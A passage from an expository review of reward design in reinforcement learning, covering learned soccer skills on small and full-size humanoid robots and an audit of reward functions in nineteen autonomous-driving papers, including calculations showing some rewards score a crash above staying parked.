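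Players that drew their training opponents from all their saved versions, rather than only the first quarter, learned unstably and ended up much weaker. Another group trained directly against the six opponents that Haarnoja and colleagues used for testing, but did slightly worse against those opponents than the players trained by self-play.

The match player also learned to defend without a reward for any particular defensive position. In ten simulated trials where a motionless opponent had the ball, the player walked to a point between the ball and its own goal before approaching. When the opponent was away from the ball, the player went straight to the ball. The penalty for conceding was enough for it to learn this, whereas Fu and colleagues had written a separate reward for defence.

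### Gains over the scripted controller

Haarnoja and colleagues compared the player's movements with the scripted routines available for the OP3, after tuning the walking and turning routines on a real robot. The table gives averages, most of them from ten trials.

| Movement | Scripted, real robot | Learned, real robot | Learned, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking (metres per second) | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
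| Turning (radians per second) | 0.71 | 2.85 | 3.19 |
| Getting up (seconds) | 2.52 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Kicking from a standing start (metres per second) | 2.07 | 2.02 | 2.12 |
| Kicking with a run-up (metres per second) | – | 2.77 | – |

The robot walked 181% faster with the learned policy than with the scripted controller, turned 302% faster and got up in 63% less time. With the learned policy, it pushes off from the edges of its feet and turns by pivoting on the corner of one foot. The scripted walk keeps the robot's weight over its feet and its soles nearly parallel to the ground.

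The learned kick was 3% slower than the scripted one from a standing start and 34% faster with a run-up of a few steps. However, the scripted routine could not take a run-up because it doesn't use the ball's position.

The learned policy's 302% advantage in turning excludes trials in which the robot fell. Haarnoja and colleagues repeated those trials until they had ten successful ones. The learned policy fell in three of 13 trials, while the scripted controller completed ten in a row. A robot in a match has to get up after a fall, so the learned policy's practical advantage in turning is smaller than 302%.

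The scripted controller was also a weak baseline for speed. Haarnoja and colleagues cite Bestmann and Zhang, who optimised conventional controllers for a simulated OP3 and reached 0.45 metres per second walking and 2.01 radians per second turning. The learned policy is only about 27% faster at walking and 42% faster at turning than those controllers. This comparison is rough because the simulated motors were unrealistically powerful and the test methods differed.

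### From simulation to the real robot

The real robot walked 13% faster than the simulated one, but it turned 11% more slowly, took 28% longer to get up and kicked 5% more slowly. Haarnoja and colleagues also started the robot face down and gave it ten seconds to get up and score past a motionless opponent. It scored in 35 of 50 attempts in simulation and 29 of 50 on the real pitch, a difference that could be due to chance. The real robot got up and kicked the ball in every attempt, so its failures came from missing the goal or running out of time.

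The robots' hip joints loosened and their joint sensors drifted, so they needed regular maintenance. The policy was also so sensitive to battery charge that a robot could play for only five to ten minutes at a time.

*Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (Spraggett, 2023) trained a 50 cm RoboCup humanoid to kick, walk and jump in simulation, using PPO, recorded human movement and randomised simulation settings. None of the skills transferred successfully to the physical robot.

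### Playing from the robot's own camera

The OP3 players depended on the motion capture system, which a robot would not have on an ordinary pitch. Tirumala, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) replaced it with the camera in the robot's head in *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The policy receives images of only 40 by 30 pixels and has a memory to keep track of objects that have left the camera's view.

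The task is harder because the robot has to find the ball before it can approach it. A designer might have added a reward for looking at the ball, but Tirumala and colleagues did not modify the earlier reward "in any way". They changed other parts of the training:

- They built realistic simulated images from photographs of the pitch, with four versions that differed in lighting and background.
- They let the head turn about 143 degrees to each side instead of 45.
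- They gave the critic the true positions of the ball and the opponent during training. This is possible because the robot does not use the critic when it plays.
- They reused experience from earlier training runs, which they found necessary for learning in both stages.

The robots learned to search for the ball and follow it with their heads. In one simulated test, Tirumala and colleagues locked every joint except those in the neck and rolled a ball past the robot, which turned its head to keep the ball in view. The existing reward encourages this behavior because a robot that loses sight of the ball gets less reward for approaching it and scores fewer goals.

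In simulation, the camera-based player walked and kicked about as well as a player given the true positions, but turned more slowly. Tirumala and colleagues note that the turning test starts with the ball behind the robot, so the camera view doesn't show at first that the robot has to turn right round. The camera-based player scored in 86% of simulated penalty attempts, compared with 82% for the player given the true positions.

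The real robot did much worse. The camera-based player scored in 40% of 20 attempts, compared with 58% for the player with motion capture. With so few attempts, the difference between the two players is uncertain, but the drop from 86% to 40% is too large to be chance. Tirumala and colleagues point to changes in lighting and motion blur, along with the hardware problems that affected the earlier robots, none of which a better reward would remove.

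An unchanged reward may not be enough for every robot that plays using a camera. *DAVIS* (Jin, Huo and colleagues, 2026) rewards a larger humanoid for keeping the ball in view.

### Learned skills inside a conventional program

*Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack* (Labiosa, Wang et al., 2024) describes a different approach for RoboCup's Standard Platform League, in which every team uses the same NAO humanoid robot. Matches last 20 minutes with five or seven robots a side, and the robots perceive the field only through their own sensors. Training one network to turn camera images into joint commands would have needed far too much computing power.

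Labiosa and colleagues started instead from the published program of B-Human, the team that won the league's top division in 2023. This program already handled vision, localisation, walking and kicking. They used PPO to train four policies that decide where to walk or in which direction to kick, and a hand-written rule chooses which policy controls the robot at any moment.

| Skill | When the robot uses it | What earned reward in training |
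|---|---|---|
| Positioning | An upright teammate is closer to the ball | Moving to an assigned position, keeping the ball in view, avoiding opponents |
| Near-goal | The robot is near the ball in the opponents' goal box | Scoring, with a penalty for moving the ball too far from the goal and some shaping rewards |
| Ball duel | An opponent is within half a metre of the ball | Approaching the ball, moving it towards the goal, scoring |
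| Mid-field | None of the other conditions applies | Moving the ball towards the goal, scoring |

None of the rewards described includes a term for getting up, staying upright or protecting the knees, because B-Human's program already controls the joints. The ball-duel reward has much the same elements as the one Hausknecht and Stone wrote for a simulated player in 2015. Stone is also an author of this paper.

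Labiosa and colleagues trained most of the skills in a fast simulator that represents robots as moving rectangles. They trained the near-goal skill in B-Human's detailed simulator, because small movements matter more near the goal. That policy learned to nudge the ball in with small sideways steps instead of kicking it.

A skill that scores more often in simulation can score less often on real robots. Against a goalkeeper in the detailed simulator, the version of the near-goal skill trained in the fast simulator scored in 77 of 100 attempts, and the version trained in the detailed simulator scored in 62. On real robots, the fast-simulator version scored in seven of ten attempts and the detailed-simulator version in nine. With a defender added, they scored in four and nine of ten attempts, respectively.

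Labiosa and colleagues also removed one skill at a time and tested a real attacker against a defender and a goalkeeper that could not kick. With all four skills, the robot scored in six of ten attempts. It scored four times without the near-goal skill, three times without the ball-duel skill and never without the mid-field skill. They conclude that every skill they removed was crucial, but with ten attempts per version, the results establish this only for the mid-field skill.

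Labiosa and colleagues' team, WisTex United, won the league's 2024 Challenge Shield, a five-a-side division that is generally less competitive than the seven-a-side Champions Cup. The team won seven of its eight matches and outscored its opponents 39–7. They believe this was the first successful use of reinforcement learning for high-level decisions in the league. It is unclear from the result how much the learned skills contributed and how much B-Human's program did, although other teams had also built on B-Human's code.

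The hand-written selection rule let the team adjust its play between matches without retraining. For example, after seeing the near-goal skill work well, the team let robots use it in a larger area. The team beat one opponent 2–1 in their first match and 8–0 in their last, and credits such adjustments for the improvement. A weakness of the rule is that each robot chooses its role without knowing which skills its teammates have selected, and the roles can change rapidly.

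## Kicking and dribbling with larger humanoid robots, 2025–2026

Most robots in newer soccer papers are larger than the OP3 and have more joints. The Booster T1 is 1.18 metres tall and has 23 joints, and the Unitree G1 has 29. The extra joints make random movements even less likely to produce a kick, so many designers now start from recordings of people.

### Copying a human kick

In *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer*, Syarubany, Jang and colleagues (2026) describe the method behind the strongest recent shooting results. Designers record a person kicking and fit the movement to the robot's body, a step called retargeting. The policy then receives a dense reward for matching the recording and further rewards for moving the ball and hitting a target.

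A typical tracking term is

exp(−e²/σ²)

where e is an error, such as the distance between the robot's foot and the foot in the recording at the same moment, and σ sets how much error the reward tolerates. The term is 1 for a perfect match, 0.78 when the error is half of σ, 0.37 when it equals σ and 0.02 when it is twice σ.

A tracking reward solves much of the exploration problem because it rewards each part of the kick separately. A reward for the ball's movement stays at zero until the robot has shifted its weight onto one leg, swung the other and hit the ball. With a tracking reward, a robot that gets only the first tenth of a second right already receives more than one that doesn't. Haarnoja and colleagues' reward for matching poses while standing up worked similarly.

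Rewarding a robot for tracking a recorded kick restricts how it can move. The recording fixes when the leg swings and which part of the foot meets the ball. If the ball is rolling or lies off to one side, the robot may have to depart from the recording and lose tracking reward. A robot trained on a single recording also learns only one kind of kick. Syarubany and colleagues cite RoboNaldo, an earlier system that favoured its right foot and did worse with high targets and those far to the side.

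A tracking reward can also change which policy is best, because a faithful copy of a kick may still miss. In *Learning Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026), the most human-looking version of the system shot poorly. The complete system, PAiD, succeeded in 99.66% of shots with the ball up to 3 metres away, apparently in simulation. Its recordings covered distances only up to 1.3 metres, so it evidently learned things from its ball rewards that the recordings did not contain.

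*Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes a looser form of imitation, in which the robot learns the general distribution of expert movements instead of having to follow a particular recording moment by moment. In one version, called an adversarial motion prior (AMP), a second network learns to distinguish the robot's movements from human ones, and the policy earns reward for movements that this network classifies as human.

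### One policy with four sets of rewards

In *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for the G1 to move, dribble, kick and trap the ball. Before the robot began learning soccer, one network learned to track human movement from about 2.5 hours of soccer recordings. A second network learned to reproduce the first network's actions from a compact code. It also learned to predict a plausible code from the robot's current posture alone, and this prediction is the motion prior.

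Shao and colleagues then froze the second network and trained the soccer policy to output only corrections to the predicted code:

code = prior's prediction + α × correction

The frozen network turns the code into commands for all 29 joints, so exploration stays close to human movement, much as it did with the 60-number motor module in DeepMind's simulated football. The soccer rewards no longer include a term for tracking a recording.

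The policy receives a command for the desired velocity of the ball or robot, and a label for the active skill. Its reward at each step is

r = shared terms + terms for the active skill

The main terms are:

| Skill | What the term rewards or penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Kicking | Ball speed and direction, and an upright body, after contact | 10 |
| Kicking | Standing still after contact | 10 |
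| Kicking | Getting behind the ball and bringing a foot to it, before contact | 3 |
| Trapping | Approaching the ball, then stopping it | 1.5 |
| Dribbling | Ball moving at the commanded velocity | 8 |
| Dribbling | Ball 0.4 metres in front of the robot | 2 |
| Dribbling | Robot moving at the commanded velocity | 2 |
| Moving | Robot moving at the commanded velocity | 7 |
| All | Torso upright | 0.5 |
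| All | Joints reaching their limits | −20 |
| All | Failure that ends the episode early | −200 |

Switching the reward terms by skill keeps them from conflicting, because a fast ball is a success after a kick but a failure after a trap. A policy that received both rewards at once would be rewarded for opposite outcomes.

Other switches, called gates, depend on what has happened in the episode. If each component has a maximum of 1, a robot told to kick can earn at most 3 points per step for its approach and 1 for facing the ball before contact. After contact, it can earn 10 for standing still and 12 for the ball's speed and direction, including a smaller term that discourages sideways movement. Waiting beside the ball therefore earns less than kicking it. If the gate for standing still requires only contact, a weak tap would also earn those 10 points, but a good kick would still earn more.

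The main trapping term is

- before contact: 1.5 × (0.1·foot near ball + 0.3·approach + 0.1·height)
- after contact: 1.5 × (0.9·ball stopping + 0.1·step + 1)

The robot earns at most 0.75 per step before contact and at least 1.5 afterwards, even if the ball bounces away. Stopping the ball can raise the reward to 3. A smaller term rewards the robot for keeping itself and the ball still. It takes effect gradually between 0.12 and 0.5 seconds after contact, which gives the robot time to control the ball.

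Dribbling has the strictest expression. If the ball's velocity differs from the command by a fraction E, and its speed by a fraction S, the term is

8 × exp(−10(E² + 0.1S²))

multiplied by gates for possession and for the gradual introduction of the reward. With both gates fully open, a ball moving in the right direction but 10% too slowly earns about 90% of the maximum. At half the commanded speed it earns 6%, and a motionless ball earns less than 0.002%. The reward looks dense, but a robot that has not yet moved the ball gets almost nothing from it.

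### What human movement added in simulation

Shao and colleagues tested each method in 2,500 simulated episodes per skill. The table gives success rates.

| Method | Kicking | Dribbling | Trapping | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no human movement | 93.96% | 0% | 94.64% | 99.96% |
| AMP | 87.48% | 46.36% | 23.08% | 99.96% |
| ASE | 0% | 0% | 49.24% | 58.60% |
| LATENT | 91.00% | 85.24% | 85.92% | 100% |
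| Full system | 97.04% | 89.88% | 83.08% | 100% |
| Without the prior's prediction | 94.40% | 89.48% | 94.00% | 100% |
| Without starts from other skills | 95.80% | 87.76% | 98.12% | 100% |

PPO kicked and trapped well using the same task rewards without human movement to imitate, so some soccer skills don't require a tracking reward. But it never learned to dribble, and its ball-speed error of 99.81% suggests that the ball hardly moved. The dribbling formula would probably produce this result if exploration rarely led to controlled touches.

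Training on human recordings did not guarantee success either. ASE, which learns a set of reusable skills from the recordings, failed at both kicking and dribbling. LATENT learns in a compact space of human movements, as the full system does, and it dribbled well.

The full system's weak point was trapping. It often blocked fast passes with an outstretched leg, and the ball rebounded too far. The trapping reward continues after a rebound, but the reward formula cannot be the whole cause, because the two reduced versions had the same reward and trapped better.

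The last row of the table shows results without a technique for linking skills, in which Shao and colleagues started 30% of training episodes from states where another skill had just ended. The technique made little difference to ordinary kicks, but in a separate test with the ball at medium distance, the full system succeeded in 87.0% of kicks, compared with 34.3% without it.

The system's movements were also closer to human movement than PPO's on one statistical measure, where lower is closer. The system scored 0.226 and PPO scored 0.328 when compared with the training recordings. When compared with recordings that no method had trained on, they scored 0.554 and 0.575, so most of the advantage was limited to familiar movements.

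### Learning to walk first

Syarubany and colleagues object that the usual method teaches a robot to walk only to reach the ball. They first trained the G1 to walk forwards, backwards and sideways and to turn, without a ball or recordings. They then added seven kicks, including sideways and backward ones, each learned from a separate recording.

Their system still tracks human movement during a kick, but a switch sets the kicking and tracking rewards to zero while the robot is walking. To test the switch, they trained versions of one kick that kept part of the tracking reward in walking mode. The table gives the average error in following speed commands.

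| Tracking reward kept while walking | Forward error | Backward error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 m/s | 0.46 m/s |
| 10% | 0.38 m/s | 0.58 m/s |
| 50% | 0.67 m/s | 0.79 m/s |

A robot told to walk backwards cannot also follow a recording of a forward kick, so even a small leftover reward interferes. RoboNaldo used the 10% setting. The experiment covered one kick, with one training run per setting, and Syarubany and colleagues caution that it does not show that the reward must be switched off completely for the full set of seven kicks.

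The reward weights used during kicks are a poor guide to how much reward the robot received from each term. After scaling, the tracking terms have a combined weight of 17, and the listed positive terms for shooting have 23.5. Yet in the five kicks with training logs, tracking accounted for 76% to 85% of the positive reward and shooting for only 10% to 15%. The robot can receive tracking rewards throughout the movement, while the largest shooting rewards depend on where the ball goes.

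Syarubany and colleagues also cut the reward for staying upright to a tenth before contact, to discourage the robot from standing still. To help with balance, they added potential-based shaping, with a potential that decreases as the robot gets closer to falling. The tracking terms give little guidance in that situation because they flatten out near zero when the error is large.

They introduced the shooting reward gradually over 5,000 training rounds. Jin and colleagues tested a similar schedule on their depth-camera robot, which learns with an AMP reward. When every reward term had its full weight from the start, success fell from 84% to 62% in simulated penalties and from 70% to 51% in a dribbling slalom. Valid contacts in the same penalty test fell to 33%, which is hard to reconcile with a 62% success rate, but both shooting and dribbling got worse. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that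 each new skill still needs hand-tuned rewards.

### Accuracy and ball speed

RoboNaldo achieved the strongest earlier result that Syarubany and colleagues cite for a full-size humanoid. On a physical robot, it missed its target by an average of 0.73 metres from 3 metres away, with peak ball speeds of 13.10 metres per second.

Their own main comparison is in simulation, with targets 5 metres away. The figures for the earlier systems come from RoboNaldo's authors.

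| System | Within 0.5 m of target | Within 1 m | Peak ball speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% | 0% | 0.78 m/s |
| AMP | 0.9% | 3.3% | 1.77 m/s |
| PAiD | 8.2% | 19.5% | 4.99 m/s |
| RoboNaldo, final stage, still ball | 36.3% | 66.5% | 14.18 m/s |
| Syarubany and colleagues, one forward kick | 44.3% | 77.5% | 3.67 m/s |
| Syarubany and colleagues, all seven kicks in one network | 15.4% | 32.2% | 2.86 m/s |

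The forward kick was more accurate than RoboNaldo's, but it covered a narrower range of directions and sent the ball at about a quarter of the speed. Speed trades off against stability. When Syarubany and colleagues raised the shooting weight several-fold in an earlier version, the robot could no longer stay upright in a second simulator.

Combining the kicks in one network caused most of the loss in accuracy. The separate networks had an average success rate of 33.2% within half a metre, compared with 15.4% for the combined network, although it still touched the ball in 96.7% of attempts. Correcting each kick's systematic error in direction raised the success rate by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8.

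PAiD's 19.5% here is far from its own reported 99.66%. Success rates from different papers clearly cannot be ranked without knowing the test.

### Kicking without a recording

Xu, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input*, taught a Booster T1 to kick repeatedly without tracking human movement. They began with rewards for walking and pointed the commanded velocity at the ball. Once the robot could chase the ball, they cut the two chasing weights from 2.0 to 0.5, removed the rewards for swinging the arms and feet, and added a term with weight 4:

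min(6, ball's speed towards the goal)

Below the cap of 6 metres per second, this term in effect rewards the ball's progress towards the goal, as Hausknecht and Stone's reward did. The cap keeps the policy from learning to kick ever faster. Unlike their reward, this one has no separate term for scoring, so a near miss receives nearly as much reward as a goal.

These rewards trained a teacher policy that received the exact positions of the ball and goal. A second policy learned to imitate the teacher using noisy, delayed information, then continued training on its own. In simulation, this further training raised its scoring rate from 52.3% to 79.5%, close to the teacher's 81.1%.

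Xu and colleagues also changed how they penalised jerky movement. The expected reward from the ball peaks just before a kick, when it can outweigh almost any fixed penalty. They therefore maximised the task reward while limiting the penalties at each step to 1.5 times the average for walking. The table compares this method with PPO at two penalty weights, in simulation.

| Method | Scoring rate | Energy use |
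|---|---|---|
| Limit on penalties | 79.5% | 108.6 J/s |
| PPO, penalty weight 1.0 | 64.8% | 255.8 J/s |
| PPO, penalty weight 1.5 | 43.4% | 185.7 J/s |

Raising the fixed penalty saved energy but led to fewer goals, while the limit both saved energy and increased goals. The kicks became somewhat weaker, but by how much is unclear because the paper gives the final policy's maximum ball speed as 4.13 metres per second in one place and 1.05 in another.

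Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HierKick*, also used a T1, but started from a controller that could already walk and turn. Five times a second, a "coach" policy adjusts the velocity that this controller should follow. The coach's reward switches with distance instead of a skill command:

- Far from the ball, it pays for commanded velocity towards the ball.
- Nearer, it pays for lining up the robot, ball and goal.
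- At the ball but far from the goal, it pays for velocity towards the goal.
- Close to both, it pays for direction and speed.

The alignment stage has a possible loophole. A well-placed robot can earn about 1 point per step by staying where it is, while dribbling at 0.5 metres per second earns 0.5 before weighting. Chen and colleagues give later stages higher weights, though they do not list the values, and penalise very small changes to the velocity command. These measures make staying in place less rewarding, although a robot could avoid the penalty by shuffling back and forth.

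In the simulator used for training, HierKick scored and stayed upright in 95.2% of trials, compared with 25.6% for an end-to-end policy and 23.2% for a version without the distances to the ball and goal as inputs. These experiments varied the controller's structure and inputs but did not test a plain reward, so they do not show how much the staged reward contributed.

### Paying for nearness at every step

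Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enabled Adaptive Multi-Task Control for Bipedal Soccer Robots*, used a riskier approach reward for Tinker, a small robot with ten joints. They tested it only in simulation. At every step the robot receives

k × (1 − d/d_max)

where d is its distance from the goal and k is a weight. This has the same form as the nearness reward in the cycling example, so standing still pays. A robot that stands idle halfway down the range earns 0.5k per step. A reward for progress would pay that amount only once, for walking all the way to the goal, and nothing for standing idle.

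Walking to the goal still has a higher return than staying put, but only slightly. If the walk takes 500 steps and γ is 0.99, idling forever has a return of 50k, while walking to the goal and then idling there has a return of about 60k. A learner that often falls on the way could easily do better by staying where it is.

The other listed terms do little to prevent this. One rewards forward speed, which encourages movement but not necessarily towards the ball. The other two penalise tilting and joint effort, and both penalties are close to zero for a robot that stays upright and barely moves. A built-in rhythm keeps Tinker stepping, so an idle robot would probably march on the spot.

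The ball does not appear in any of the terms, but Zhang and colleagues show the robot finding the ball in a corner and shooting, and they credit "ball-seeking" parts of the reward. The printed formula may therefore be incomplete, or it may also use "goal" for the ball. They report that the total reward rose to about 200 during training, but give no scoring rate. With this formula, the total could rise because the robot kicked better or because it spent longer near the goal.

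### Results on physical robots

The other systems all ran on physical robots. The definition of success differs from row to row of the table, so the results can't be used to rank the systems.

| System and test | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, four kicking tests | 85.6% | 82.5% |
| Syarubany and colleagues, accurate kicks | 15.4% | 49 of 122 (40%) |
| Xu and colleagues, goals | 79.5% | 10 of 15 (67%) |
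| Chen and colleagues, goals without a fall | 95.2% and 89.8% in two simulators | 80%, number of trials not given |
| Jin and colleagues, penalties | 85% | 87 of 147 (59%) |

The small drop that Shao and colleagues report between simulation and the physical robot is misleading because the two tests defined success differently. A simulated kick had to have the right speed and direction and leave the robot balanced, but a physical kick only had to go in the right direction. In a separate comparison, the error in ball speed rose from 8% in simulation to 47% on the robot, and the distance the ball travelled after a trap rose from 0.31 to 1.07 metres. The robot also relied on a motion capture system to locate the ball.

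Syarubany and colleagues' physical robot hit its target in 47% of forward kicks and 53% of sideways kicks, but only 20% of backward ones. It appears to have done better than in simulation, but the simulated figure summarises 16 saved versions of the network, whose results varied widely. The physical targets were also less than half as far away, although the permitted error in angle was no larger.

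Xu and colleagues recorded ten successes in 15 attempts, which is too few attempts to estimate the scoring rate precisely. The result is compatible with a true rate of about 38% to 88%.

Some of the remaining errors come from the simulators rather than the rewards. Shao and colleagues simulated a rigid ball, but a real ball deforms when kicked. They suspect this is why the real ball left the robot's foot faster than intended.

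## An audit of reward functions in nineteen driving papers

In soccer, the true reward is clear because goals decide the match, but driving has no such score. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and checked whether their reward functions measured good driving. Thirteen of the papers came from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and six from respected venues closer to driving research.

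Knox and colleagues examined ten of the papers in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode, so they wrote to the other nine papers' authors for the missing details.

### Why a drive is hard to score

Knox and colleagues list many attributes of a good drive: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. The designer has to measure all of these and combine them into one number, although they have different units. Breaking the law, for example, can lead to a loss of money, hours in court or time in prison.

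Even progress is difficult to measure well. Suppose the reward is the share of the route completed. A car that always stops halfway averages 0.5 per trip, and so does a car that completes half its trips and never starts the others. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second car, because the first would leave them halfway to work every day.

Passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and local residents may also disagree about how much each attribute matters, and the right balance may differ between regions. Knox and colleagues found no established method for judging how well a reward function serves them all. In their experience, designers usually train a policy, watch it drive and decide whether they like the result.

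Finally, feedback comes late. Much of a drive's value depends on whether the car arrives, which may be an hour after the decisions that mattered. This delay makes credit assignment difficult and tempts designers to add shaping rewards.

### The eight checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that a designer can apply to a reward function. Failing any of the first five reveals a fault, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

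| Check | What to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving rather than an outcome, with no guarantee that they are safe | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping |
| 2. Wrong order | A worse drive with a higher return than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards put a crash above a parked car |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and staying parked have equal returns | 0 of 9 demanded more safety than a drunk teenage driver shows |
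| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained policy that earns extra reward | No catastrophic case, one subtle one |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but do not affect the reward | All 10 missed at least one |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Several terms that count the same outcome | No count given |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Changes to the reward that make the agent perform better | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
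| 8. Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward or the task | 9 of 10 papers |

The denominators differ because some checks need details that Knox and colleagues had only for the ten papers they studied closely. In one of those ten, the car apparently could not crash, so the checks on crashes cover only nine papers.

### Rewards for a way of driving

Thirteen papers clearly used shaping, two arguably did, and four did not. The shaping terms rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or keeping away from other vehicles, and penalised them for changing lanes or steering away from straight ahead. Each term is usually sensible but sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

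Potential-based shaping would have left the best policies unchanged, but the papers did not use it. Knox and colleagues closely studied ten papers, including eight of the 13 that used shaping. None of those eight separated its shaping reward from its true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe, and only two acknowledged using shaping.

The count of 13 depends on judgement. Knox and colleagues treat a penalty for overlapping the opposite lane as shaping, but driving on the wrong side of the road is usually illegal, and obeying the law is one of their own eight attributes. They made an allowance of this kind for a paper that rewarded keeping to the right, which some US states require. A different reader might move a paper or two out of the 13, but most of the examples are harder to defend as outcomes, such as being exactly in the centre of the lane, which no passenger or regulator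 needs.

### Scoring the original CARLA reward

CARLA is a driving simulator with towns, traffic and pedestrians. To introduce it, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, trained an agent with A3C, a policy-gradient method that runs several copies of the task in parallel. The reward at each step was

r = 1000·Δprogress + 0.05·Δspeed − 0.00002·Δdamage − 2·Δsidewalk − 2·Δopposite lane

where Δ means the change since the previous step. Progress is in kilometres towards the destination, so each metre earns 1 point. Speed is in kilometres per hour. The last two terms use the share of the car's footprint that overlaps the sidewalk or the opposite lane.

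Knox and colleagues scored three drives on a 1 km route at 60 km/h, without discounting:

- **Parked:** the car never moves and earns 0.
- **Success:** the car earns 1,000 for the distance and 0.05 × 60 = 3 for its speed, a total of 1,003.
- **Crash halfway:** the car earns 500 for the distance and 3 for its speed, then loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the damage. The total is about 501.

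A car that drives 500 metres and crashes therefore scores 501 points more than one that stays safely parked.

Knox and colleagues assumed that damage runs from 0 to 1. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe it only as the cumulative impact from collisions and give no range, but the result hardly depends on the range. If the simulator measured damage as momentum, in kilogram-metres per second, a 1,500 kg car crashing at 60 km/h would have a damage score of 25,000, and the penalty would be half a point. The damage would have to exceed 25 million to cancel the other 501 points.

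The telescoping described earlier causes another fault in the reward. Because every term is a change, a car loses 2 points when it mounts the sidewalk and gets them back when it leaves. Without discounting, it could drive most of the route on the sidewalk with no net penalty. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, spending ten seconds on the sidewalk reduces the return by 2 − 2 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 1.27 points, which the car can recover by driving another 1.27 metres.

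The trained agent drove badly, reaching its destination on 7% of trips through traffic in the training town, compared with 83% for an agent that learned by imitating recorded driving. On average, the trained agent strayed into the opposite lane every 0.18 km, hit a static object every 0.42 km and hit another car every 0.58 km.

These results do not show how much of the problem came from the reward. A collision ended the training episode, so an agent that crashed early lost the points it could have earned on the rest of the route. An agent that optimised this reward well would have crashed less. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point instead to the difficulty of the task and to how they trained the agent. They did not search extensively for good training settings or use the data augmentation that the imitation learner had.

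They also suggest that a "large negative reward" explains why the agent hit pedestrians only once every 17.8 km. But their published formula has no separate term for pedestrians, and its damage term has a very small weight.

### Nine rewards and a parked car

Knox and colleagues repeated this calculation for eight other rewards, assuming route lengths and speeds where the papers did not report them. They ignored discounting because they considered it part of the learning method rather than the task.

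| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection with a blocked view | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout in CARLA | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Original CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CARLA, with imitation before reinforcement learning | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| CARLA, with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
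| CARLA, with a reward for matching a set speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Highway driving | about 670 | 0 | about 1,360 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

For the crowd task, the appendix gives the crash a return of −515.71, a figure that omits the effect of the car's speed on the penalty. The table uses −2,342, which follows from the full formula and matches the paper's later calculations.

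A parked car scores higher than one that crashes only under the rewards for the crowd and intersection tasks. In most of the others, the car earns points for speed or distance at every step, and these soon outweigh a single collision penalty. In the roundabout task, a car moving at 5 metres per second earns 4.9 points every tenth of a second, so it makes up for the collision penalty of 10 in about a fifth of a second.

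A completed trip has the highest return under all nine rewards, so a policy that can drive safely has a reason to do so even under a reward that fails this check. The failure matters when the car cannot complete the trip safely, for example in thick fog. Under seven of the rewards, the car would then get a higher return by setting off and crashing halfway than by staying parked.

The racing game is a special case, since real-world safety standards do not apply to it, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge.

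### How many crashes a reward allows

A reward can put the parked car above a certain crash and still be far too tolerant of risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculate the indifference point, the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Suppose a 10 km trip pays 1 point per kilometre and a crash costs 10. Parked scores 0, success scores 10, and a crash halfway scores 5 − 10 = −5. The equation becomes

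0 = 10p − 5(1 − p)

which gives p = 1/3, or one success for every two crashes. The successful trip covers 10 km and the two failed ones cover 5 km each, so the car drives 20 km and crashes twice. Under this reward, driving beats staying parked as long as the car averages more than 10 km per crash.

In general, the distance per crash at the indifference point is

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the trip

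With a crash penalty of C, the invented trip gives p/(1 − p) = (C − 5)/10, and the formula simplifies to C kilometres per crash. A designer who requires 500,000 km per crash therefore needs a penalty of 500,000 points. A penalty of 100 points allows a crash every 100 km, though it may look severe next to a reward of 1 point per kilometre.

The two real rewards that passed the previous check do badly here. The indifference point is 1.02 km per crash for the crowd task and 0.11 km per crash for the intersection task. Knox and colleagues estimated a crash rate for drunk US drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37. The crowd reward would still favour driving with a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as this estimate.

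The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Knox and colleagues assumed routes of only 40 metres through the crowd and 20 metres through the intersection. Such places contain far more hazards per kilometre than an average road, and police reports leave out many minor bumps that a simulator would count. But the crash rates per trip are unacceptable too. At its indifference point, the intersection reward allows one crash for every five successful crossings, and the crowd reward allows one for every 25 successful trips.

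### Loopholes and missing outcomes

Some faults become visible only after training. If a trained car behaves badly, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the return of that drive with the return of the same drive with the bad behaviour removed. If the bad drive has the higher return, the reward probably contains a loophole.

The auditors found no driving equivalent of Randløv and Alstrøm's circling bicycle. They suspect that designers notice such obvious failures during development and change the reward to remove them. In the racing game, a reward for staying in the middle of the track caused a subtler failure by stopping the cars from taking the best line.

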